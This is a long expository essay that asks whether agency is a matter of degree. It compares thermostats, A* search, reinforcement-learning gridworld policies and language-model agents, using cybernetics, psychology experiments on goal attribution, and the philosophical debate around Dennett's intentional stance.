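# Is agency a matter of degree? Thermostats, search algorithms, RL policies and language models compared

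## The four systems and what it would mean to order them

Agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Philosophers apply the word to people who act for reasons, biologists to organisms that keep themselves alive, and computer scientists to programs that carry out tasks. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) drew from this literature the common idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. A thermostat seems to meet all three conditions, since it senses the temperature, switches a heater and keeps a room warm, yet few people would call it an agent in the sense in which a person is one. One response to this problem is to treat agency as a matter of degree, with the thermostat near the bottom, people near the top, and search algorithms, trained policies and language models somewhere between. Whether that works depends on how these systems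 operate and on what "more agency" would mean.

### How the systems work

A household thermostat takes in one number, the room temperature, and outputs one of two commands, heater on or heater off. *Relay Control*, an online engineering text, gives the rule in terms of a set point and a tolerance d. The heater turns on when the temperature falls to the set point minus d, turns off when it rises to the set point plus d, and stays as it was anywhere in between. For home heating, d is typically 0.5 to 1 degree Fahrenheit. With a set point of 68 and a d of 1, the heater starts at 67 and stops at 69. At 68 it may be on or off depending on what happened last, so the device has one bit of memory. According to *Types of Feedback Control*, a University of Exeter teaching page, the gap between the two switching temperatures keeps noise from repeatedly switching the heater.

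A thermostat's dial shows only part of its goal. The wiring determines whether a device set to 68 drives the room toward 68 or away from it. In a thermostat, the wiring turns the heater on when the room is cold. If the contacts were reversed, the device would heat a hot room at the same dial setting.

A* (pronounced "A star") is a search algorithm that finds the cheapest route through a network. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it. In go a map of junctions and road lengths, a start, a destination and a heuristic, which is a rule for estimating the distance still to go from any junction (straight-line distance will do). Out comes a list of junctions. The algorithm gives every junction n that it has reached a score,

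f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimate of what remains. It then extends the route from whichever junction has the lowest score. Suppose junction A lies 3 km from home with an estimated 6 km to go, and junction B lies 4 km from home with an estimated 4 km to go. B scores 8 and A scores 9, so the algorithm tries B first, although A is nearer. If the road from B to the destination turns out to be 7 km long, that route totals 11, and the algorithm goes back to A. If the road from A is also 7 km, the total is 10, and A* returns the route through A. So long as the heuristic never overestimates, the answer is a shortest route.

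A* has an explicit goal. The destination is one of its inputs, and the road lengths determine which route is shortest. But A* only returns a list, and somebody else drives the route.

Chess search belongs to the same family and is harder to dismiss as an agent. Given a position, the program tries its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on down to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates who is winning. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best resulting score. The rules define its goal as checkmate, and the evaluation function uses a numerical stand-in for that goal. Unlike A*, which stops after one search, the chess program searches again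 from the new position after each of the opponent's replies.

A gridworld policy is the product of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves by trial and error. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the method as a cycle of observation, action and reward. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number the environment returns at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a grid of 25 cells with an exit in one corner, the states are the cells and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. If each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the exit adds 10, a four-step route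 to the exit earns 6 points and a six-step detour earns 4.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input or history of inputs. In the gridworld, it can be a table with 25 rows, one for each cell, and four probabilities in each row. Training adjusts the table to increase the total reward over a whole run. Dung (2025) points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that this teaches such systems to forgo the largest immediate reward for a larger total later. Many methods also shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay; at a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. When training ends and the numbers in the table no longer change, the policy is frozen. It still takes a cell as input and outputs a step. The goal was in the reward function, which was part of the training environment, so deleting that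 function would not change how the frozen policy moves.

Reward is easy to confuse with utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, and it need not be part of any machine. In the gridworld, the total reward of a route can serve as its utility. An observer could assign the thermostat a utility of 1 whenever the room is within a degree of the set point and 0 otherwise, though the device contains no such function. The vocabulary of decision processes also fits the thermostat. Temperature and heater position can serve as states, on and off as actions, and the thermostat's rule as a policy. Fitting this vocabulary is therefore no evidence of how much agency a system has.

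A language model fits this description too. Its input is a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. After "The kettle is on the", the model might give "stove" a probability of 0.5 and "table" 0.1. A bare language model only produces these probabilities, so to generate a paragraph, a separate program repeatedly draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict text and then usually train it further to give useful answers. Neither training objective is present when the model runs, just as the reward is absent from the frozen gridworld policy, so any explicit goal would be in the prompt.

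A language-model agent is the same model inside a loop with tools, memory and a task. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest Friday train to Leeds and an entry in the calendar. The model produces text containing a search command, and the surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the text. Given this longer text, the model produces a command to create the calendar entry. The loop ends when the model outputs a message saying the job is finished. The goal here is a sentence in the same stream of text as the search results, and the output now includes changes to the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of one underlying model can vary hugely with its tools and environment, so "the language model" has no single place in an ordering until someone specifies the set-up.

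### Purposeful machines, 1943 and after

The attempt to sort machines by purpose is newer than the thermostat but older than the other three systems. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they developed the idea into a general scheme in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which proposed classifying behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving aside its internal structure.

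Their scheme classifies behaviour in a series of steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of the output, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random if not. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful, because a clock's designer has a purpose but its movement isn't directed at a final condition, as a target-seeking torpedo's is. They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the action along the way according to the remaining error. Finally, they divided feedback behaviour by whether it is predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be.

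Degrees come in only at the last fork. The cat's chase is first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The order depends on the number of paths, not on how far ahead the prediction reaches, so a chess program that searches twelve moves deep is not performing twelfth-order prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the apparent gap between humans and other mammals might come from humans' capacity for higher orders of prediction, in which case a seeming difference in kind would result from a difference in degree.

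This scheme classes a thermostat with its heater as purposeful, guided by feedback and non-predictive, like the amoeba. A* is hard to place because no signal from the destination corrects the route once the algorithm has returned it. The paper concedes that each division arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and that many other classifications were available. The phrase "may be interpreted" also leaves open who does the interpreting.

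AI textbooks define agents by how they can be described from the outside. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An agent function, which maps every possible history of inputs to an action, completely describes the agent's behaviour. A thermostat easily meets this definition. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth list thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs, companies and countries. The first edition of the same book, in a section called *Agents*, also included the wind, gravity and a lamp. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, they add that a heater thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, though it arguably does not know that these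 are its preferences.

The textbook definition of an agent covers all four systems but gives no way to rank them. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", so the fact that a thermostat fits the definition shouldn't be read as a discovery about thermostats. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Poole and Mackworth likewise treat whether an agent has purposes as a modelling assumption, and they grade intelligence rather than agency.

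### Four things a "spectrum" could be

Someone who calls agency a spectrum may mean only that the word has vague borders. A virus is a borderline case of a living thing, but a cat is not more alive than a mouse. Agency could likewise be a yes-or-no property with some borderline cases. The thermostat would be one of them, but all clear cases of agents would be agents to the same extent, so we could measure only whether a system is an agent.

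Ranking systems by agency means putting them in order, without measuring how far apart they are. The Society of Automotive Engineers, for instance, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the vehicle needs no driver under any conditions. Level 4 is above Level 2, but it makes no sense to call it twice as automated. A ranking can also include a minimum that a system must meet to count as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives systems graded scores on a list of features and still finds that a thermostat, which "carries a setpoint and little else", falls short of being an agent. The thermostat gets a partial score for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching.

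On a numerical scale, the distances between systems are meaningful as well as their order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of empowerment, which measures how far a system's actions can influence what it will later sense. They present it as running from 0 to 1, with systems that can only observe close to 0. With such numbers, one could claim that the step from thermostat to chess program is smaller than the step from chess program to language-model agent. But empowerment doesn't depend on a system's goals. A robot that moved at random would have as much of it as a purposeful robot with the same body in the same room, so empowerment could measure at most one ingredient of agency.

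The remaining possibility is to use several scales at once. Dung proposes five (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons) and counts system A as having more agency than system B if A scores at least as high on all five and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some scale, neither has more agency. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared.

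Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of four now-dated systems are a convenient example. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and they assigned the levels by judgement, not measurement.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Go program) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

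Under Dung's rule, Claude with tools ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs have no order. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other dimension, and the car scores higher than both language models on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Adding up each system's levels would give a single ranking, with the car first at 14 and Claude second at 13. But if generality counts double, the two tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. The levels are also only ranks, so one step of autonomy may not be worth one step of generality.

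Researchers also disagree about which scales to use. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven capacities, including representation, learning and planning, and doubt that anything above the most basic agency, that of a motion-sensitive light switch, fits on a single scale. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses only preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A thermostat might score fairly high on preference rigidity because it never departs from its set point. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) also has seven scales, but they include social and creative agency, on which a thermostat, A* and a gridworld policy would presumably all score zero.

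The choice of scales matters because adding one can make it impossible to rank two systems. Once each system leads on some scale, adding more scales can't make them rankable again. Two scales are enough to cause this among the test systems. A thermostat changes the temperature of a real room without help but never looks ahead, while A* compares routes many junctions long but changes nothing outside the computer.

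## What leads people to see a system as an agent

One way to choose the scales is to find out which features lead people to treat something as an agent. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, often with films of moving shapes. A triangle has no face or body to suggest a mind, and an experimenter can change one feature of its motion at a time.

### Moving shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. In the first experiment, 34 undergraduate women watched the film and wrote down what happened in it. All but one described the figures as living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story, commonly about two men quarrelling over a woman. The remaining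 woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but she once called the large triangle "he".

In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or domineering, and 33 said the disc entered the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel traced such answers to particular motions. For example, the large triangle seems to win because it hits more often and the small one ends up motionless against a wall. They also ran the film backwards for 44 other women. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The questions asked what "kind of person" each figure was, so these answers are only weak evidence that the reversed film by itself leads viewers to see people.

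The 1944 study had no film of shapes moving aimlessly for comparison, but later researchers made one. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes a now standard set of twelve animations in which two triangles bounce about without interacting, move in coordination, or interact in ways that suggest thoughts and feelings. Viewers' use of intentional words varies with the type of movement, so motion alone doesn't explain the effect. The review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* also notes that some researchers consider self-started motion too ambiguous to distinguish living things from lifeless ones.

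### Efficient action and varied means

Adults may simply have learned to talk about cartoons in this way, which is one reason to test infants. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used habituation, a method in which infants watch one event until they lose interest and then see a changed version. Researchers take longer looking as a sign that the new event is unexpected. (The "intentional stance" of the title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.)

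One group of infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. A control group saw the same jump, but with the obstacle beyond the goal, where it blocked nothing (Liu and Spelke, 2016). The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the larger one. Infants in the first group looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. The control group showed no such difference. The first group had apparently come to expect the small circle to take the shortest available path to its goal.

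Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that an infant can make this prediction from the obstacle and the end state alone, without attributing beliefs or desires to the circle. Adults do something similar when they say a thermostat is keeping the room at 68 degrees without supposing that it wants anything.

Psychologists widely believed that self-started movement triggers reasoning about goals. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, tested this in three habituation experiments and found that infants attributed goals without that cue. They propose that infants apply goal-based reasoning to anything whose behaviour fits the principle of efficient action, rather than first recognising an agent by its features and then looking for its goal.

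It also matters whether a system varies how it pursues a goal. An earlier study had suggested that younger infants attribute goals only to humans and human-like creatures. But *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) used a plain moving box that slightly varied its approach while keeping to efficient routes, and the infants attributed a goal to it. The paper calls variability the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent, though one experiment with a box can't rank it against every other cue.

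Efficient movement isn't always enough for people to see something as an agent. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, showed 152 three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, a person reaching for an object. The infants looked longer at inefficient reaches only when the person's touch visibly changed the object's state, and they did not look longer when there was a short delay between the touch and the change. Kiraly and colleagues (2003) discuss results by Amanda Woodward in which infants did not attribute goals to unfamiliar hand actions. Infants may not depend on any single cue. Beier and Carey (2013) describe several redundant ways that infants identify agents, including by whether something looks like a person and whether it reacts to what someone else does.

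### Working backwards from actions to goals

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the expectation of efficiency into a mathematical model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts from observed actions and finds the goal that best accounts for them. The model assumes that an agent with goal g, in state s, takes action a with probability

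P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g)),

where Q is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after starting with that action, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the cheaper action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at a high β it almost always takes a shortest route. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) P(g).

Suppose a dot can go north or east on an open grid, with goal A four steps to the north and goal B four steps to the east. A is three steps away after a step north and five after a step east. If each step costs 1 and β is 1, a dot heading for A goes north with probability 0.88, and a dot heading for B goes north with probability 0.12. If both goals start out equally likely, one step north raises the probability of A to 0.88 and a second raises it to 0.98. A step east would lower the probability of A, unless a wall blocked the way north.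 The infants' expectations about the jumping circle depended on the obstacle in the same way.

Baker and his co-authors showed people a figure moving through simple mazes with three possible goals and asked them at various points how likely each goal was. The average ratings correlated above 0.9 with the predictions of a model in which the figure's goal could change along the way.

This is good evidence about how people decide which goal an agent has. But the model is built on the assumption that the figure is an agent. Testing that assumption would require comparing the model with one that treats the figure as a device, described directly by its input-output rule, as Bayesian agent-or-device tests do. A good fit also doesn't show that the figure plans. The frozen gridworld policy only looks up the current cell in a table, yet an observer using inverse planning would soon identify the exit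 as its goal.

### Agency apart from experience

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about their mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot came between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but was roughly level with a dead person on experience. So people can see a good deal of agency in something they think feels nothing.

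Ladak and his co-authors extended the method to 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each of 975 US participants rated about half of them from a name, a picture and two sentences of description. The agency score, from 0 to 100, averaged two ratings: how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

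Some of these systems resemble the four test systems. AlphaZero, which plays chess by searching ahead, was among the highest-rated. AgentGPT, an early language-model agent, scored higher than ChatGPT, which the survey presented only as a chatbot. Both AlphaZero and AgentGPT scored higher than the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that is probably the closest system on the list to a thermostat.

The ratings don't establish that people grade agency by planning ability, because planning was part of the question, so systems known for planning were bound to do well. Participants also read that AgentGPT achieves complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks, while ChatGPT answers questions and provides information, and they may have been rating those descriptions.

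The order changed when Ladak and colleagues asked about moral agency, which they measured by how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how much it would deserve to be held responsible. A Tesla self-driving car scored highest among the AI systems, at 55, while Cicero ranked fairly low. People therefore seem to rank systems differently on the ability to pursue goals than on responsibility for the results.

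### Chatbots

With chatbots, some researchers have turned from visible features to how people treat a system. In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) define agency as a social status, a licence to act that people grant and monitor. Anicker and Flaßhoff also ran an experiment with ChatGPT. Timaite and Castelle (2025) report in *Agents without Agency* that, in a questionnaire afterwards, some participants regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is therefore not a quantity inside a model, and that claims about its "increasing agency" make no sense. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, because people can disagree about a quantity that exists, such as the height of a hill.

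Some evidence suggests that language strengthens the impression that a system is an agent. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. The Uehiro Oxford Institute notes that in studies of infants, the ability to communicate often matters more than physical resemblance to a typical agent. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that describing an AI system in grammatically agentive terms also changes how much responsibility people assign to it and to its makers.

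*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that vary how much agency an AI system has in a story about harm and measure how far people consider the system a cause of that harm. The experiments can show what people infer from agency, but not what leads them to see a system as an agent.

### Tested features and assumed ones

Researchers have tested five features that might lead people to see a system as an agent: efficiency, varied means, self-started motion, visible effects and language, though they manipulated language less cleanly than the others. Efficiency and varied means have the best support, at least in infants, and self-started motion turned out to be unnecessary. The systems compared in this report display the other four features in different combinations.

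| System | Efficient routes | Varied means | Visible effect | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, only one heater | Yes | No |
| A* | Yes | Yes, if the map changes | No | No |
| Gridworld policy | Yes, where it trained | Yes, from different cells | Only in the grid | No |
| Language-model agent | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, through tools | Yes |

There is much less evidence that people see a system as an agent because of its planning depth, its ability to keep a goal when circumstances change, or its world model (internal information that predicts the effects of actions). Theorists often treat these as marks of agency, but the experiments above build them into the questions, the descriptions or the model of the observer. To test planning depth, an experimenter could show two groups the same chess moves, telling one that the program searched twelve moves ahead and the other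 that it looked the moves up in a table. A difference in their ratings would show that planning matters to people apart from the behaviour it produces.

### Does knowing the mechanism remove the agency?

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, participants on average attributed a moderate level of agency to chatbots. But when the researchers asked whether chatbots are responsible for their actions, the most common explanation (39%) was that chatbots are programmed code and lack agency, with one participant calling them "nothing more than an elaborate set of code".

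Using a system more doesn't necessarily have the same effect. The University of Waterloo reported that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. That finding concerns consciousness, not agency, and people who see a mind in the chatbot may choose to use it more. Still, using a system and understanding how it works could push judgements in opposite directions. A direct test would be to show all participants the same behaviour but explain the mechanism to only half of them. None of these studies did so.

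Suppose someone who thinks a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm opens the cover, sees how the switch works and stops thinking so. The thermostat still turns the heater on at 67 degrees and off at 69. If agency is a capacity of the device, opening the cover didn't change how much it has, so at least one of the two judgements was wrong. The fact that the thermostat is a mechanism doesn't show which one, because people have mechanisms too.

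Learning how a system works sometimes corrects a real mistake about it. The explanation is evidence against agency when it changes what we should expect the system to do in other circumstances. Someone who learns that Heider and Simmel made their film by moving cardboard triangles between exposures, for example, also learns that the large triangle would not have gone around a new obstacle. A thermostat's owner, however, may open it and learn nothing new about what it would do.

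Any definition of "agent" has to fit ordinary judgements to some extent, because people already use the word and their use determines what it means. A measure that ranked thermostats above dogs would presumably be measuring something else. But individual judgements can still be wrong. People use "poisonous mushroom" to mean one that harms people who eat it, and they sometimes mistake a poisonous mushroom for a safe one.

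The infant experiments suggest how a judgement of agency could be wrong in the same way. Infants who saw the circle as goal-directed also expected it to go straight once the obstacle was gone. A frozen gridworld policy trained with a wall in its path would look just like that circle as it went around the wall. If someone then removed the wall, the policy would still follow its table and take the detour, whereas A*, given the new map, would return the straight route.

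## Agency as the usefulness of explaining behaviour by goals

An observer can predict most of the gridworld policy's moves by assuming it is heading for the exit. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if such predictions succeed. If his test is applied to agency, a system is an agent to the extent that goals are useful for explaining its behaviour. A thermostat and a person would then differ in how well such explanations work and how much of their behaviour they cover.

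### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a chess player could try to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to work out how the machine's electrical state will change, which is possible in principle but involves far too many variables. From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware, assumes the machine works as designed, and works through the program's instructions. People do something similar when they predict from an alarm clock's dial when it will ring. From the intentional stance, the player also assumes the design is good, and asks which move would be best for the machine.

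To make such a prediction, the player needs to know the program's goals, the constraints on it and the information it has. Suppose the player leaves a knight where the program's rook can take it, with a bishop ready to take the rook in return. The program's goal is checkmate, and keeping valuable pieces usually helps with that. The rules of chess limit its moves, and its information includes the position of every piece, including the bishop. A rook is worth more than a knight, so the player predicts, without reading any code, that the program will leave the knight alone.

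The program might still take the knight. If it searches only one move ahead, it will miss the bishop's reply, and someone who had read the code could have foreseen the mistake. In other positions, several moves may be equally good, or the program may play too well for the player to find its best move. A beginner facing a modern chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any particular move. Even so, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimated that perhaps half a dozen legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the stance rules out most of the others.

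In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. Under his definition, a system is intentional if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not it really has them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

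### From the thermostat to a person

Dennett's argument that believers differ only in degree has roughly these steps:

1. To have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.
2. The stance works on a simple thermostat, though barely.
3. One can imagine turning the thermostat into something as versatile as a person by gradually adding senses, ways of acting and uses for its internal states.
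4. At no point in this series does real belief begin.
5. So the thermostat and the person differ in degree.

He first attributes about half a dozen beliefs to the thermostat, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then withdraws most of this. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different parts. Strictly, it registers only that something is too high or too low.

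Dennett then adds an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell the device how cold it is, and enough geography for it to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job, since a controller that looks for shivering people and buys boiler fuel is badly suited to driving a train. Its internal states are therefore more and more specifically about the temperature of this room. People are at the far end of the series, with so many connections to their surroundings that almost any substitution in those surroundings would change their state. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a system starts to have a real representation of the world.

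The last step does not follow from the lack of a sharp line alone. Belief, like being alive, could be a yes-or-no property with some borderline cases in the middle of the series, and the thermostat could clearly lack beliefs.

The devices in Dennett's series do differ in something measurable, which is the number of other jobs each could do without internal changes. That number can rank some systems, but it ranks them by belief only if the first premise is true, and the series assumes that premise rather than supporting it. The number is an even less certain guide to agency, since a weather station with a hundred instruments has rich connections to its surroundings but steers nothing. The additions also come in two kinds, sensing and acting, so there may be no way to rank a thermostat with only the eye against one with only the ability to buy fuel.

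In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a principled place to draw a line. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat fails this test because one switching mechanism explains everything it does. The gridworld policy arguably does better. Its table has 25 separate rows, and their common feature is that they lead to the exit. "It looks up the row" misses this, because it would be equally true of a table that led nowhere. But Bennett's condition may have borderline cases too. An engineer could give a thermostat a second mechanism for warming the room, then a third, and it would be hard to say which one made talk of goals appropriate.

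### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had already defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguished legitimate ascriptions from useful ones. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

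McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. He was stricter than Dennett about ascribing anything more, and gave the thermostat no opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He admitted that the ascription was partly a provocation and that engineers can understand a thermostat without it.

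But talking about beliefs was of some practical help in a larger system. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was true, because the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and failed due to a stuck valve. McCarthy also denied that complexity is what matters, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but harder to ascribe beliefs or goals to.

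In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied that the study of the mind starts from facts such as humans having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He argued that if "that hunk of metal on the wall" had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. Searle thought people speak metaphorically when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and that they do so because tools are extensions of their own purposes. He also insisted that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

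Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he argued that a computer's understanding is zero, like his own understanding of Chinese. In his Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle then imagined that some of the symbols come from a robot's camera and others move its legs. The man still understands nothing, so Searle concluded that the camera and legs add no understanding. If he is right, an engineer could add senses and abilities to Dennett's thermostat indefinitely without ever giving it beliefs.

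McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never said that all machines have beliefs. He ascribed beliefs only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. A child who learns that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it" into thinking the room is hot can correctly predict that the furnace will shut off. McCarthy compared including a case as simple as the thermostat to including 0 and 1 in the number system, even though nobody needs numbers to handle an empty set or a single object.

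The candle example is a good answer to the worry that minds would be everywhere, because no similar story helps anyone predict a lump of rock. It doesn't settle whether the thermostat literally believes anything, since the child's prediction would come true even if "fool" were a metaphor. Searle acknowledged that he gave no argument for his claim that the thermostat has no beliefs, and a theory can sometimes correct a judgement that people are sure of. His objection is also less damaging to agency than to belief, because steering outcomes toward a goal doesn't obviously require understanding. The thermostat keeps the room warm whether or not it understands anything. But anyone who holds that real goals require real beliefs will want an answer to the Chinese room argument before accepting this.

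### The machine that looks everything up

A system might also behave as if it were pursuing goals intelligently without any intelligent processing inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible continuation for every possible conversation of, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints its next line. It might plead, bargain or change the subject to avoid a question, and an observer could predict it well from the intentional stance, even though it only looks up strings. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

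He thought some mechanisms, such as the table, are too simple to be intelligent, whatever behaviour they produce. But he also thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved as we do, just because their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours.

A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build the machine. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even a table covering only the opening message would be far too large. Dennett also argued that slightly increasing the number of inputs a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, yet the brain is compact and fast and can keep learning new things. He inferred that the brain must use some efficient, extendable way of representing the world. If a machine that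 could actually exist gives sensible replies to an open-ended range of remarks, that is strong evidence that it does more than look them up.

This reply defends the intentional stance as a source of evidence but not as a definition. If having goals means being predictable in a certain way, the giant table would have goals even if it is impossible to build. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, defends the behavioural view differently, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

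Small lookup tables exist, such as those chess players use, which list the best move in every endgame position with up to seven pieces. A program that consults one plays those endings perfectly without searching. The frozen gridworld policy is also a table, but it has no separate row for "this cell, with no wall", whereas Block's table has an entry for everything anyone could type. If agency is a capacity to steer, the range of situations a table covers may matter more than the fact that it is a table. Someone who thinks an agent must work out what to do will disagree and say that whoever filled in the entries did the work.

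### Fictions and real patterns

If anyone may adopt the intentional stance toward anything, agency can look like a useful fiction. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answered that the stance gave no new power to predict, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit.

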